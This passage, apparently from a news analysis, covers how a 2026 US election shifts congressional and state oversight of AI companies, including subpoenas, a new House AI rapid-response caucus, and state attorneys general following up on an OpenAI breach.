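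Subpoenas are probably the most immediate way the election helps outside oversight because, unlike laws, they don't need the president's signature. If Trump vetoed a safety bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him. They would need four Republican senators just to get a contested bill past a filibuster. A bill that only Democrats support might pass the House and go no further, so Trahan has a reason to keep Obernolte on board even if she has to give up some of her changes.

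The new House caucus is a more modest attempt to prepare for the next incident. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, leads it with Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, members intend to act as a rapid-response group, using their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out the cause and advise Congress.

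In July 2026 Congress had no such caucus, and members learned about the breach from OpenAI's statements and the press. But a caucus is an informal association that cannot demand records. It will depend on the companies' willingness to talk, as METR did, unless a committee with subpoena power takes up its questions.

The states may take their next steps sooner. Democrats won six more governorships and took over attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Iowa. Iowa's outgoing attorney general led the August letter ordering OpenAI to preserve its records, and her successor will have to decide whether to ask for them.
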